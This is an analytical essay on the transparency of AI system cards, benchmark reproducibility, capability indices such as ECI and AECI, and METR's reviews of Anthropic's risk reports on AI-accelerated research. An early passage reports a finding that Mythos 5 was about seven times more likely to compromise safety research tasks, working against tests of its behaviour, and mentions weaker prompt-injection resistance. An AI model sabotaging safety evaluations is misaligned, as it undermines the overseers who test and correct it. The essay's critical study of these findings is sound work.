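A team led by Michael A. Riegler at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were. The team did not test the models. Simula's summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists four obstacles to reproducing the results: internal testing frameworks, proprietary evaluation methods, large computing budgets, and configurations that Anthropic does not offer through its public API, the interface that programs use to reach a model.

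The team found similar practices at the other companies, but in the cards it reviewed, Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about contamination and about comparisons with competitors' models. Anthropic's scores may still be no more accurate than anyone else's.

The card's entry for Terminal-Bench 2.1 discloses a comparison well. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a public harness and got 83%. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, got 81% with the same harness and effort setting. Anthropic reported both figures, and its summary table lists a third, the 83.4% that GPT-5.5 scores in OpenAI's own harness. The two-point gap between Anthropic's result and Harbor's is small enough to be chance. With 89 tasks and five attempts at each, random variation between attempts alone gives each average a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the difference between the two averages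 has a standard error of up to 2.6 points.

Simula is harsher on safety. According to its summary, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula also reports weaker resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and worse handling of self-harm. It accepts that Anthropic disclosed all this, but complains that the company did so quietly, under a reassuring headline.

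This complaint is partly right. The card's executive summary leaves out the sevenfold increase and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. On prompt injection, it highlights a record low on one outside benchmark, although the model came between two of its predecessors on coding and computer-use safety tests. But the executive summary does mention the regressions on suicide and self-harm, so Anthropic didn't bury those. Simula's own summary also leaves out the rates behind "seven times", which could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

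Anthropic told readers that they could not reproduce the scores on at least two benchmarks through the public API. This counts against Simula's further suggestion that the card overstates how verifiable its results are.

### What it would take to check four results

On Humanity's Last Exam, one of those two benchmarks, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools, but some questions took longer than the one hour that the API allows. Anthropic doesn't say how many, and that number would be the most useful single addition. If 50 of the 2,500 questions ran over, for example, they could account for at most two points of the score. With a list of these questions and the model's answers to the others, a partner with access could rerun the others and compare the results.

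Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5 on the same exam, six points lower. The switches to Opus 4.8 probably explain little of this gap. Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% in Anthropic's test, about nine points below Mythos 5, so replacing Mythos 5 with it on a typical 9% of the questions would lower the score by less than one point. Artificial Analysis also seems to have scored Opus 4.8 lower than Anthropic did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts Fable 5 "more than 7 percent" ahead of Opus 4.8, and if that means percentage points, Opus 4.8 got less than 46%. Most of the gap would then come from differences in how the two ran the exam.

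The other benchmark is GraphWalks, which fills the model's input with a large network of linked nodes. The model has to find, for example, all the nodes exactly three steps from a starting point. Anthropic reports 79.4% for Mythos 5 on the longest problems of this type, which exceed the API's limit of one million tokens. If Anthropic published the model's answers, outsiders could check the scoring without access to the model, because a short program can compute the correct answers. They would still have to trust that the published answers came from Mythos 5.

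They would also need to know the effect of a change that Anthropic made to the scoring. GraphWalks uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of nodes in the model's answer that are right, and recall is the share of the right nodes that the answer includes. When no node qualifies, a model that correctly lists none still scores zero under the published rule. Anthropic gives full marks in that case and also reworded an ambiguous instruction. Both changes are sensible, but Anthropic took GPT-5.5's 45.4% from OpenAI's launch post, and it isn't clear from the GraphWalks pages whether OpenAI had made the same changes. Reporting Mythos 5's score under both rules, with both wordings, would show how much of its 34-point lead depends on the changes, though they are unlikely to explain all of it.

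Outsiders cannot reproduce Mythos 5's score of 54.9% on SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software repairs that involve screenshots and design sketches, because Anthropic ran it with an internal harness. Information about the harness is in the card for an older model, Opus 4.7, but a written description may not be enough. On June 25 Anthropic corrected its description of BenchCAD, another benchmark that it ran in its own version (section 8.16.4, though the changelog says 8.15.4). The description had included a grading change that was not yet in the runs behind the published scores, so for 16 days anyone following it would have graded answers differently from Anthropic. For SWE-bench Multimodal, the smallest useful disclosure would be the code changes that the model submitted. Outsiders could test those without the harness, though they would still need it to find out whether the model can produce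 the changes again.

Time is the main obstacle to reproducing the results on FrontierSWE, which has 17 very long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a compiler. A model gets five trials at each task and up to 20 hours per trial, so a full test can take 1,700 hours. Fable 5 came first with 2.12, apparently an average rank, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 3.26. Anthropic or the benchmark's makers could publish the programs from all 85 trials, and outsiders could measure how fast and complete they are in much less time than the model took to write them. To reproduce the score, outsiders would also need the other models' results, because it seems to be a rank.

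A random sample also makes a test cheaper to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic let the model use up to a million tokens per question. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, a run that reached the limit on every question would cost $125,000, though a real run surely costs far less. A rerun of 100 random questions would cost at most $5,000. The standard error of the rerun's score would be about five points, small enough to detect a published score 15 points too high but not one three points too high.

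### Contamination on Humanity's Last Exam

Simula defines a contamination disclosure as an admission that a developer accidentally trained a model on test material. That is too narrow, because readers also benefit from knowing that a company checked for overlap and found none, and how it checked. The definition also leaves out cases where a model with a web browser finds answers during the test that were never in its training data.

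Anthropic guarded against this second problem when it ran Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Like Meta, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and it published the list in an appendix. It then had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript and flag any where Mythos 5 seemed to have found answers on such sites. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

Marking these answers wrong is a strict rule, since the model might have solved some of the questions without help. If there were 50 confirmed cases, all with the right answer, the score would have been 66.5% before the correction, and marking them wrong would have lowered it to the published 64.5%. Removing those questions from the test instead would have given 65.8%.

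But the card's account of the exam doesn't include the number of confirmed cases or the score before the correction. Every 25 cases could move the score by one point, so a reader can't tell whether the correction was small or large. The number of cases could also help explain why tools added only 5.5 points for Mythos 5, compared with 7.9 for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and 8.1 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have caught Mythos 5 finding answers more often than the other two, or the questions Mythos 5 still got wrong may have been ones that a web search doesn't help with.

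The blocklist doesn't address training data, and the exam's questions had been public for well over a year. The card's account of the exam describes no check for memorised answers. For the SWE-bench coding tests, Anthropic refers readers to its screening in the Mythos Preview card. For two mathematics tests, it relied on the problems' dates instead. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after Anthropic had collected "almost all" of the training data, and the ArXivMath problems came from papers from March and April. Dates are good evidence because outsiders can check when a problem appeared, but they have to trust Anthropic about when data collection ended.

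Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors, but Simula also found that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data.

### Is a longer card a more open one?

A comparison from July 2026 counted 319 pages for the Fable 5 card, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3, and found no card for Gemini 3.5. The absence of a Gemini 3.5 card from the comparison is weak evidence against Google, which may have published one elsewhere or later.

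The comparison makes the gap in benchmark reporting look bigger than it is. Only 56 of Anthropic's 319 pages contain capability results. The alignment assessment takes up 119 pages, and another 34 deal with the model's possible welfare. If a competitor left out the welfare section, its scores would be no harder to check. Companies also divide their material differently among documents. Anthropic publishes separate risk reports, and its card refers readers to at least three older cards for details of its methods.

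Long cards are also hard to read and to keep consistent. In a review of the card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz planned to pass quickly over whatever had changed little since the last three cards, although small changes between cards can matter. For the first 16 days after publication, the card gave two different ratings of the risk from misaligned behaviour, "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body.

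Still, the invisible safeguard is a point in favour of long cards, because a 26-page card might have left it out. Anthropic described it in a few sentences of a huge document, readers found them within a day, and the company changed its policy by the following day.

Page counts are a poor guide to whether a reader can check a particular score. The Terminal-Bench entry takes less than a page and gives the version, the harness, the number of tasks and attempts, the effort setting, the memory limit and the share of trials that fell back to another model. The entry for Humanity's Last Exam is about as long but leaves out the two numbers a reader most needs: how many questions ran over an hour and how many answers Anthropic marked wrong.

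### Reasons for keeping tests private

There are good reasons to keep some test material private. Contamination is less likely for a private test such as RiemannBench, a set of 25 research-level mathematics problems on which Mythos 5 scored 55.0%. Some material would also be dangerous to publish. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and publishing questions about this with model answers would help the same people. Other material is commercially sensitive. CursorBench, from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, uses real coding tasks from the company's own work and from outside traffic, so publishing it could expose private code. A developer's harness may also contain techniques that a competitor would like to copy.

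None of this justifies withholding the number of questions that ran over time, the number of answers marked wrong or a score under a second grading rule, because publishing those figures would not reveal any questions, dangerous knowledge or code.

When a test's questions have to stay private, publishing a few sample tasks still lets specialists judge how hard the test is. A random sample is better than one the company picks, and the test's makers have to retire the tasks they publish. But publishing samples doesn't make the score on a small test more precise. RiemannBench has 25 problems with four attempts at each, so the standard error of its score is between 5 and 10 points, depending on how much the problems differ in difficulty.

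A sealed test set gives better protection because the owner keeps the questions and developers see only the scores. The Legal Agent Benchmark has a public set and a sealed set held by the legal AI company Harvey. Opus 4.8 scored 9.6% on the public set and 10.4% on the sealed one. If it had memorised the public tasks, its public score should have been higher, unless the sealed tasks were easier. The summary table doesn't allow this check for the new model, because it gives only the public score for Mythos 5 (16.9%) and the sealed score for Fable 5 (13.3%).

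Test questions stay private only if the tester can run them without giving them to the developer. Anthropic required every Fable 5 user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation therefore declined to run its private puzzles, but said it would publish results if it could test the model without giving up the questions. An exception to the retention rule for such testers would have allowed the test to go ahead.

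Anthropic (2026) ran most of the tests in the card itself, but outside organizations ran some of them. Cursor measured 72.9% for Fable 5 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 on its own benchmark, and Artificial Analysis evaluated Mythos 5 on CritPt, a physics test. Outside results like these are more persuasive than the company's own figures because the company doesn't control the grading, but readers should still check the arithmetic in accounts of them. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 reportedly passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined 22.0%. If Opus 4.8 took over on 35% of the tasks, as the article implies, the combined figure should be 21.0%.

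## Capability indices with similar names: ECI, AECI and OECI

A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic reports an AECI in its system cards, and since November 2026 commentary on OpenAI's models has mentioned an OECI. Despite their similar names, ECI and AECI draw on different benchmarks, and their numbers are not comparable.

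### How the public index works

Once the best models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, evaluators switch to a harder one, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may never have been tested on the same benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare such models. Three of its five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

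The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability raises it to about 73%, and a second unit raises it to 88%. Equal steps in capability therefore don't produce equal steps in score. The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from too hard to too easy. With a slope of 3, a capability one unit above the difficulty gives an expected score of 95%.

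The method estimates C, D and a by finding the values that best reproduce the measured scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an older and a newer benchmark link the two, so the method can place models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale, so someone has to choose it. A model with capability 3 should score 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 1, but capability 103 and difficulty 102 give the same score, as do 30 and 20 with a slope of 0.1. In their paper, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. On the public leaderboard, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and it may revisit both anchors. Judging by these models, one unit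 in the paper corresponds very roughly to 25 to 30 points on the leaderboard.

Epoch AI has also changed the public index since the paper. The index now uses 41 benchmarks and Bayesian modelling, which builds uncertainty into the results. Each update refits the whole system, so an old model's ECI can change even if nobody has tested that model again.

### Anthropic's version and its change of name

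Anthropic introduced its index in the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 7, 2026. The index applies Epoch's method to different data, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic warns that its values are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, because few benchmarks and models connect the internal results with the external ones.

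The card's first version didn't clearly distinguish the two indices. On April 8, Anthropic made four corrections, one of which revised the naming "to disambiguate Anthropic's internal fork of ECI from the public leaderboard". A fork is a copy of a project that then develops separately. Anthropic renamed its fork the Anthropic ECI, or AECI.

The correction left some of the old wording in place. The section's title is still "ECI Capability trajectory", so a reader who looks for AECI in the table of contents won't find it. At least one outside summary confuses ECI with AECI. Under the title *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it describes a method "introduced in Anthropic's RSP evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview", although Epoch's index already existed in 2025. Someone relying on that summary could compare a rival model's score on Epoch's leaderboard with Mythos Preview's AECI and get a meaningless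 ranking.

Anthropic published the AECI values as a chart. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, calls it "pretty but hard to read". The consultant had to extract the numbers from the image. Epoch's tables give a value and an uncertainty interval for each model, and the code behind the paper is public.

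### What the name OECI leaves open

OpenAI's index is harder to describe with confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expands the name as "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index" and discusses it between OpenAI's assessment of AI self-improvement and its safeguards. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has no entry by that name between those two, so the index is presumably part of the self-improvement assessment. It seems to be a recent addition, since the corresponding part of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reports five separate tests of the company's own and no index.

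OECI could mean at least two different things. OpenAI could have added private tests to Epoch's method, as Anthropic did, in which case the results would need to be converted to Epoch's scale. Or it could have run Epoch's public benchmarks on its own models, including unreleased ones, in which case the results might already be on that scale. A reader has to know which OpenAI did before comparing an OECI value with anything.

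### How the choice of benchmarks changes the result

Suppose model A is better at coding and model B at mathematics. Every benchmark has difficulty 2 and slope 1. Model A scores 73% on each coding test and 50% on each mathematics test, and model B does the reverse. With difficulties and slopes held fixed, the values of C that fit best are:

| Benchmarks in the index | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
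| One coding, one mathematics | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Two coding, one mathematics | 2.64 | 2.31 |
| One coding, two mathematics | 2.31 | 2.64 |

An extra coding test puts A ahead by a third of a unit, perhaps eight to ten points on Epoch's public scale, even though neither model has changed. One extra test matters much less in an index of 41 benchmarks, but the weakness remains. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a version of it, in which a benchmark split into two halves of similar difficulty would count about twice.

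In Epoch's own figures, the order of the models differs between the general and software scores. Lee reports a general ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software alone, Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra, 167 to 164. On mathematics, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170. A bare "164" from Epoch could therefore be Fable 5.1's general score or GPT-6 Astra's software score.

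In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most Claude models rank higher on the software version of ECI than on the general one, although the gap in mathematics may be closing. Epoch AI has also made a version from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. If Anthropic's internal tests lean towards coding, which would be natural for a company that sells coding tools, AECI will make its models look better than the public index does, even if Anthropic doesn't intend this.

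The company calls benchmark selection its greatest source of uncertainty. To get error bars, it refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars show how much the result depends on individual benchmarks. They don't account for a bias in the whole collection, because nearly every random 80% would share it.

Indices built from different benchmarks often agree well. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), ECI had a correlation of 0.95 with an index built from other benchmarks, across 118 model versions. Replacing one index with the other changed the paper's main rate by only about 3%. The choice of index may hardly matter when studying hundreds of models over several years.

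The difference between indices matters more for the few models at the top. With a correlation of 0.95, predicting one index from the other leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 standard deviations. The best models advanced by about 1.2 standard deviations a year in that study, so the error equals about three months of progress. The leading companies are often closer together than that. They are hard to separate even on a single index. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the intervals in September were similarly wide, GPT-6 Astra's two-point general lead may have been noise.

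### Trends and conversions

Trends are sensitive too, partly because the analyst has to choose where to divide the periods. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the AECI of its best models over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With three dividing points, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Ho and colleagues used a similar method for the whole industry, dividing at April 2024, and got 1.95. Epoch AI has also compared kinds of model instead of periods, and found that the frontier rose 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 with non-reasoning ones, a ratio of 2.3.

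These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Comparing the 4.3 from AECI with the 1.95 from the public data doesn't show that Anthropic sped up more than twice as much as the industry, because the benchmarks, models and dividing points all differ. Ho and colleagues also tested their detector on synthetic data with no speed-up, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A bend in such a line is a reason to investigate, and Anthropic and its reviewers disagree about what the bend in the company's line means.

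A threshold set on one index can't be used unchanged on another, and converting it requires models that have a value on both. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, repeated its analysis with other measures by replacing its threshold in ECI points with the value at the same percentile of its papers on each scale. The threshold became 94.7 on the scale of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and 5.0 on Artificial Analysis' index.

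Anthropic could make such a conversion easy by publishing a table of AECI values for models that have a public ECI. It must already have many of these values, because most of the models in its dataset come from Epoch's. Outsiders could then work out an approximate conversion and see which models' relative scores change most between the two indices.

### Why a company would keep its own index

The best argument for an internal index is that a company with harder private tests can measure its best model more precisely than the public can. The logistic curve flattens near the top, so easy benchmarks barely separate strong models. On a benchmark with slope 1, a model four units above the difficulty should score 98.2% and a model five units above it 99.3%, a difference of about one percentage point that chance can easily hide. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its collection were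 below Mythos Preview's level and that this made the model's AECI more uncertain.

Private tests can also cover work that outsiders can't reproduce. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix, and on writing code for OpenAI's own hardware. An internal index can include models before release, or models the company has decided not to offer generally, like Mythos Preview. This helps a company notice a sudden jump in ability before customers get the model.

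These reasons justify having an internal index, but they don't justify publishing only a chart. Anthropic describes the method as reproducible from public benchmark scores, so it could report a second value for each model based on public tests alone. A large difference between the two values would show that the result depends heavily on the private tests. Anthropic could also state how many of the internal benchmarks cover coding, mathematics and other subjects. Neither disclosure would reveal any test questions.

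Mowshowitz (2026) is sceptical of how Anthropic turns numbers into decisions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review from November 11, describes the company's risk assessments as "ultimately a function of vibes", in which the numbers go up and Anthropic then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of these decisions are good but, just before discussing AECI, objects to the one on AI-accelerated research. Mowshowitz also asks what higher number on the biology tests would have triggered the threshold. Ten days later, Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" level for self-improvement.

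The question about biology tests applies at least as well to AECI. In April, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was compressing two years of progress into one, counting only progress caused by AI. The slope ratio was below two with one dividing point and well above two with another. Anthropic based its decision mainly on other evidence, and no AECI value would have settled it alone. In daily use at the company, Mythos Preview didn't seem close to being able to replace research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic also traced the gains it could identify to human research.

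### A procedure for unfamiliar terms

A reader can handle any unfamiliar term in an evaluation report the same way, by finding its definition, inputs, unit, version and threshold, and then restating the claim without the term. The details below are for the two indices with a published description.

| What to find | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Capability that best fits scores on many benchmarks | Same method, with Anthropic's data |
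| Inputs | 41 benchmarks | Hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal |
| Unit | Points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 | Points not comparable with ECI |
| Version | Epoch updates the data periodically | Fit reported in the April 2026 card |
| Threshold | None, since it only compares models | Two years of progress in one, caused by AI; not an AECI value |

GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, is said to have an ECI of 142. Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores. Its data on individual models are more concrete. They show that GPT-5 mini solved 78% of the problems on a mock mathematics competition and 19% of those on FrontierMath, a much harder test. Citing these two scores leaves out the other benchmarks, but it helps readers picture what the model does and gives them figures they can check.

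The claim that the AECI trend steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 means that, on a collection of mostly private tests, Anthropic's best models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, depending on where the later period begins. The claim is understandable, but outsiders can't check it because they don't have the list of tests or the scores.

The version is especially important to check when a claim compares a new model with an old one. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because graders, datasets and other details change. For an index, the reader should look for a chart or table in which the publisher has recalculated both models' scores together.

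Suppose someone writes that a new model "gained five points on OECI". Without the index's definition, a reader can conclude only that the model did better on some tests by some amount. To interpret the gain, the reader needs to know which benchmarks the index uses, how large a point is, whether both models' values come from the same fit, and at what level OpenAI would act differently. A reader who can't find this information in the card should say what is missing and leave the five points out of any comparison.

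## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. In both, it had to judge how far AI could take over or speed up the company's research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than the safeguards against them. The research nonprofit METR reviewed both judgements and published its own estimate in November.

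### Sixteen answers in February

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low" because the company's best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to fully automate research. Most of the tests meant to measure this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

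Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one without an answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it published one review of the original text and another of the corrected text.

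The answer options are a bigger problem than the miscount. Sixteen researchers who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who each put it at 1%, but only the second group's estimates would support "very low". METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also thought the survey's wording might push staff towards low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" a stricter safety level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-ups were unlikely to raise the estimate. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had only summaries of them. After running randomized trials with software developers, METR also doubted that people can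 judge how much AI changes their own work.

Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because a model that can't replace a researcher could still speed up progress enormously by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

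### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report came out on the 14th and covered the period to July 15. It rated automated research "low", up from "very low" in February's summary table. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) incorrectly says the rating stayed at "low". The mistake is understandable, because the sentence after February's table describes all four of that report's main risks as "low".

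In August Anthropic also wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold based on it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the July version as requiring that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

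METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk in July had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

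The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That seems right, and that wording would not have revealed any research secrets. Anthropic's best defence is that it thought the estimate was too high, but it could have said that publicly too.

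### What doubled?

People use "AI is speeding up research" for several different quantities, and the published figures for them range from below 2 to 12.

| Quantity | Published figure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 2024 |
| Staff's own estimate of their speed, October | about 12 times | presumably, working without AI |
| Speed of research, August | significantly faster, below 2 times | the same research without AI |
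| Rate of model improvement, October | about 2 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) and the last from METR. The August comparison is based on Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up research. For example, a researcher might need ten days to test an idea, five to write the code and five to wait for the experiment. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the coding takes half a day and the whole test takes 5.5 days, so research is 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast.

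Now suppose the company's models had been improving by ten points a year, five from better methods and five from more computing power for training. If methods improve 1.8 times as fast and computing power grows as before, the models gain 9 + 5 = 14 points a year. Coding is then 10 times as fast as before, research 1.8 times as fast, and model improvement 1.4 times as fast. For model improvement to double, methods would have to contribute 15 points a year instead of five.

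Cotra works through this chain in the other direction. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If models improve twice as fast overall, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

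With the same computing power, doubling this progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate from nine to about ten, close to the 12 that staff reported. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the estimate assumes that labour counts for half. If it counted for a third, tripling progress would take 27 times the labour. The figure of 12 also comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

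The amount of code engineers write is even harder to interpret. According to a discussion of a post by Kwa, who works at METR, instant coding could at most double an engineer's output if half of the work is not coding and each piece of code still needs the same amount of that other work. An eightfold rise in output therefore suggests that the work has changed. For instance, engineers may now write code for ideas they would once have dropped, and most of those ideas may still fail.

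### METR's estimate

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the actual rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

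The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's private capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa adds that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

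According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate otherwise. Adding the unreleased internal models makes a lasting change look more likely. This is a good example of what inside access adds, because no outsider could have plotted the points for those models.

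METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, while stressing that this was a guess. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If improvement rose from 10 to 20 points a year, AI would account for eight of the ten extra points, and without it the models would now gain 12 points a year. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it (20/12). So METR could be right that improvement had doubled since the earlier period, even if Anthropic was also right that AI did not yet make research twice as fast as it would be without AI.

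The threshold is closer to METR's comparison. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the wording in the August report as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". But METR's baseline is not quite the policy's either, because the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. METR warned that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A faster baseline would make the ratio smaller.

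Summaries published within a day omitted or changed some of these details. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention well-specified tasks in that sentence. Cotra's summary gives the baseline as the previous twelve months, but METR used a period of about 19 months.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's access and Anthropic's power over publication changed during the year.

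| METR publication | What the reviewers used | What Anthropic could do | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, on the February report's research section | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Redact or veto | None |
| October, on the August report's misalignment section | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redact or veto | None |
| November, assessment of acceleration | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

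The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light, and its terms predate a new arrangement. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that six people received company equipment and workspace.

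For the November assessment, METR saw training metrics, forecasts for a future model, benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when staff began using them. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR reached a conclusion.

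METR's greater access led to more redactions, so the lack of redactions in its earlier reviews doesn't show that they were more open. Anthropic decided what to remove, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR's list of removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

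Anthropic said it redacted confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and also called the details commercially sensitive. The safety reason is plausible, since knowing which methods work would help a rival build stronger models sooner. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and a reader can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction.

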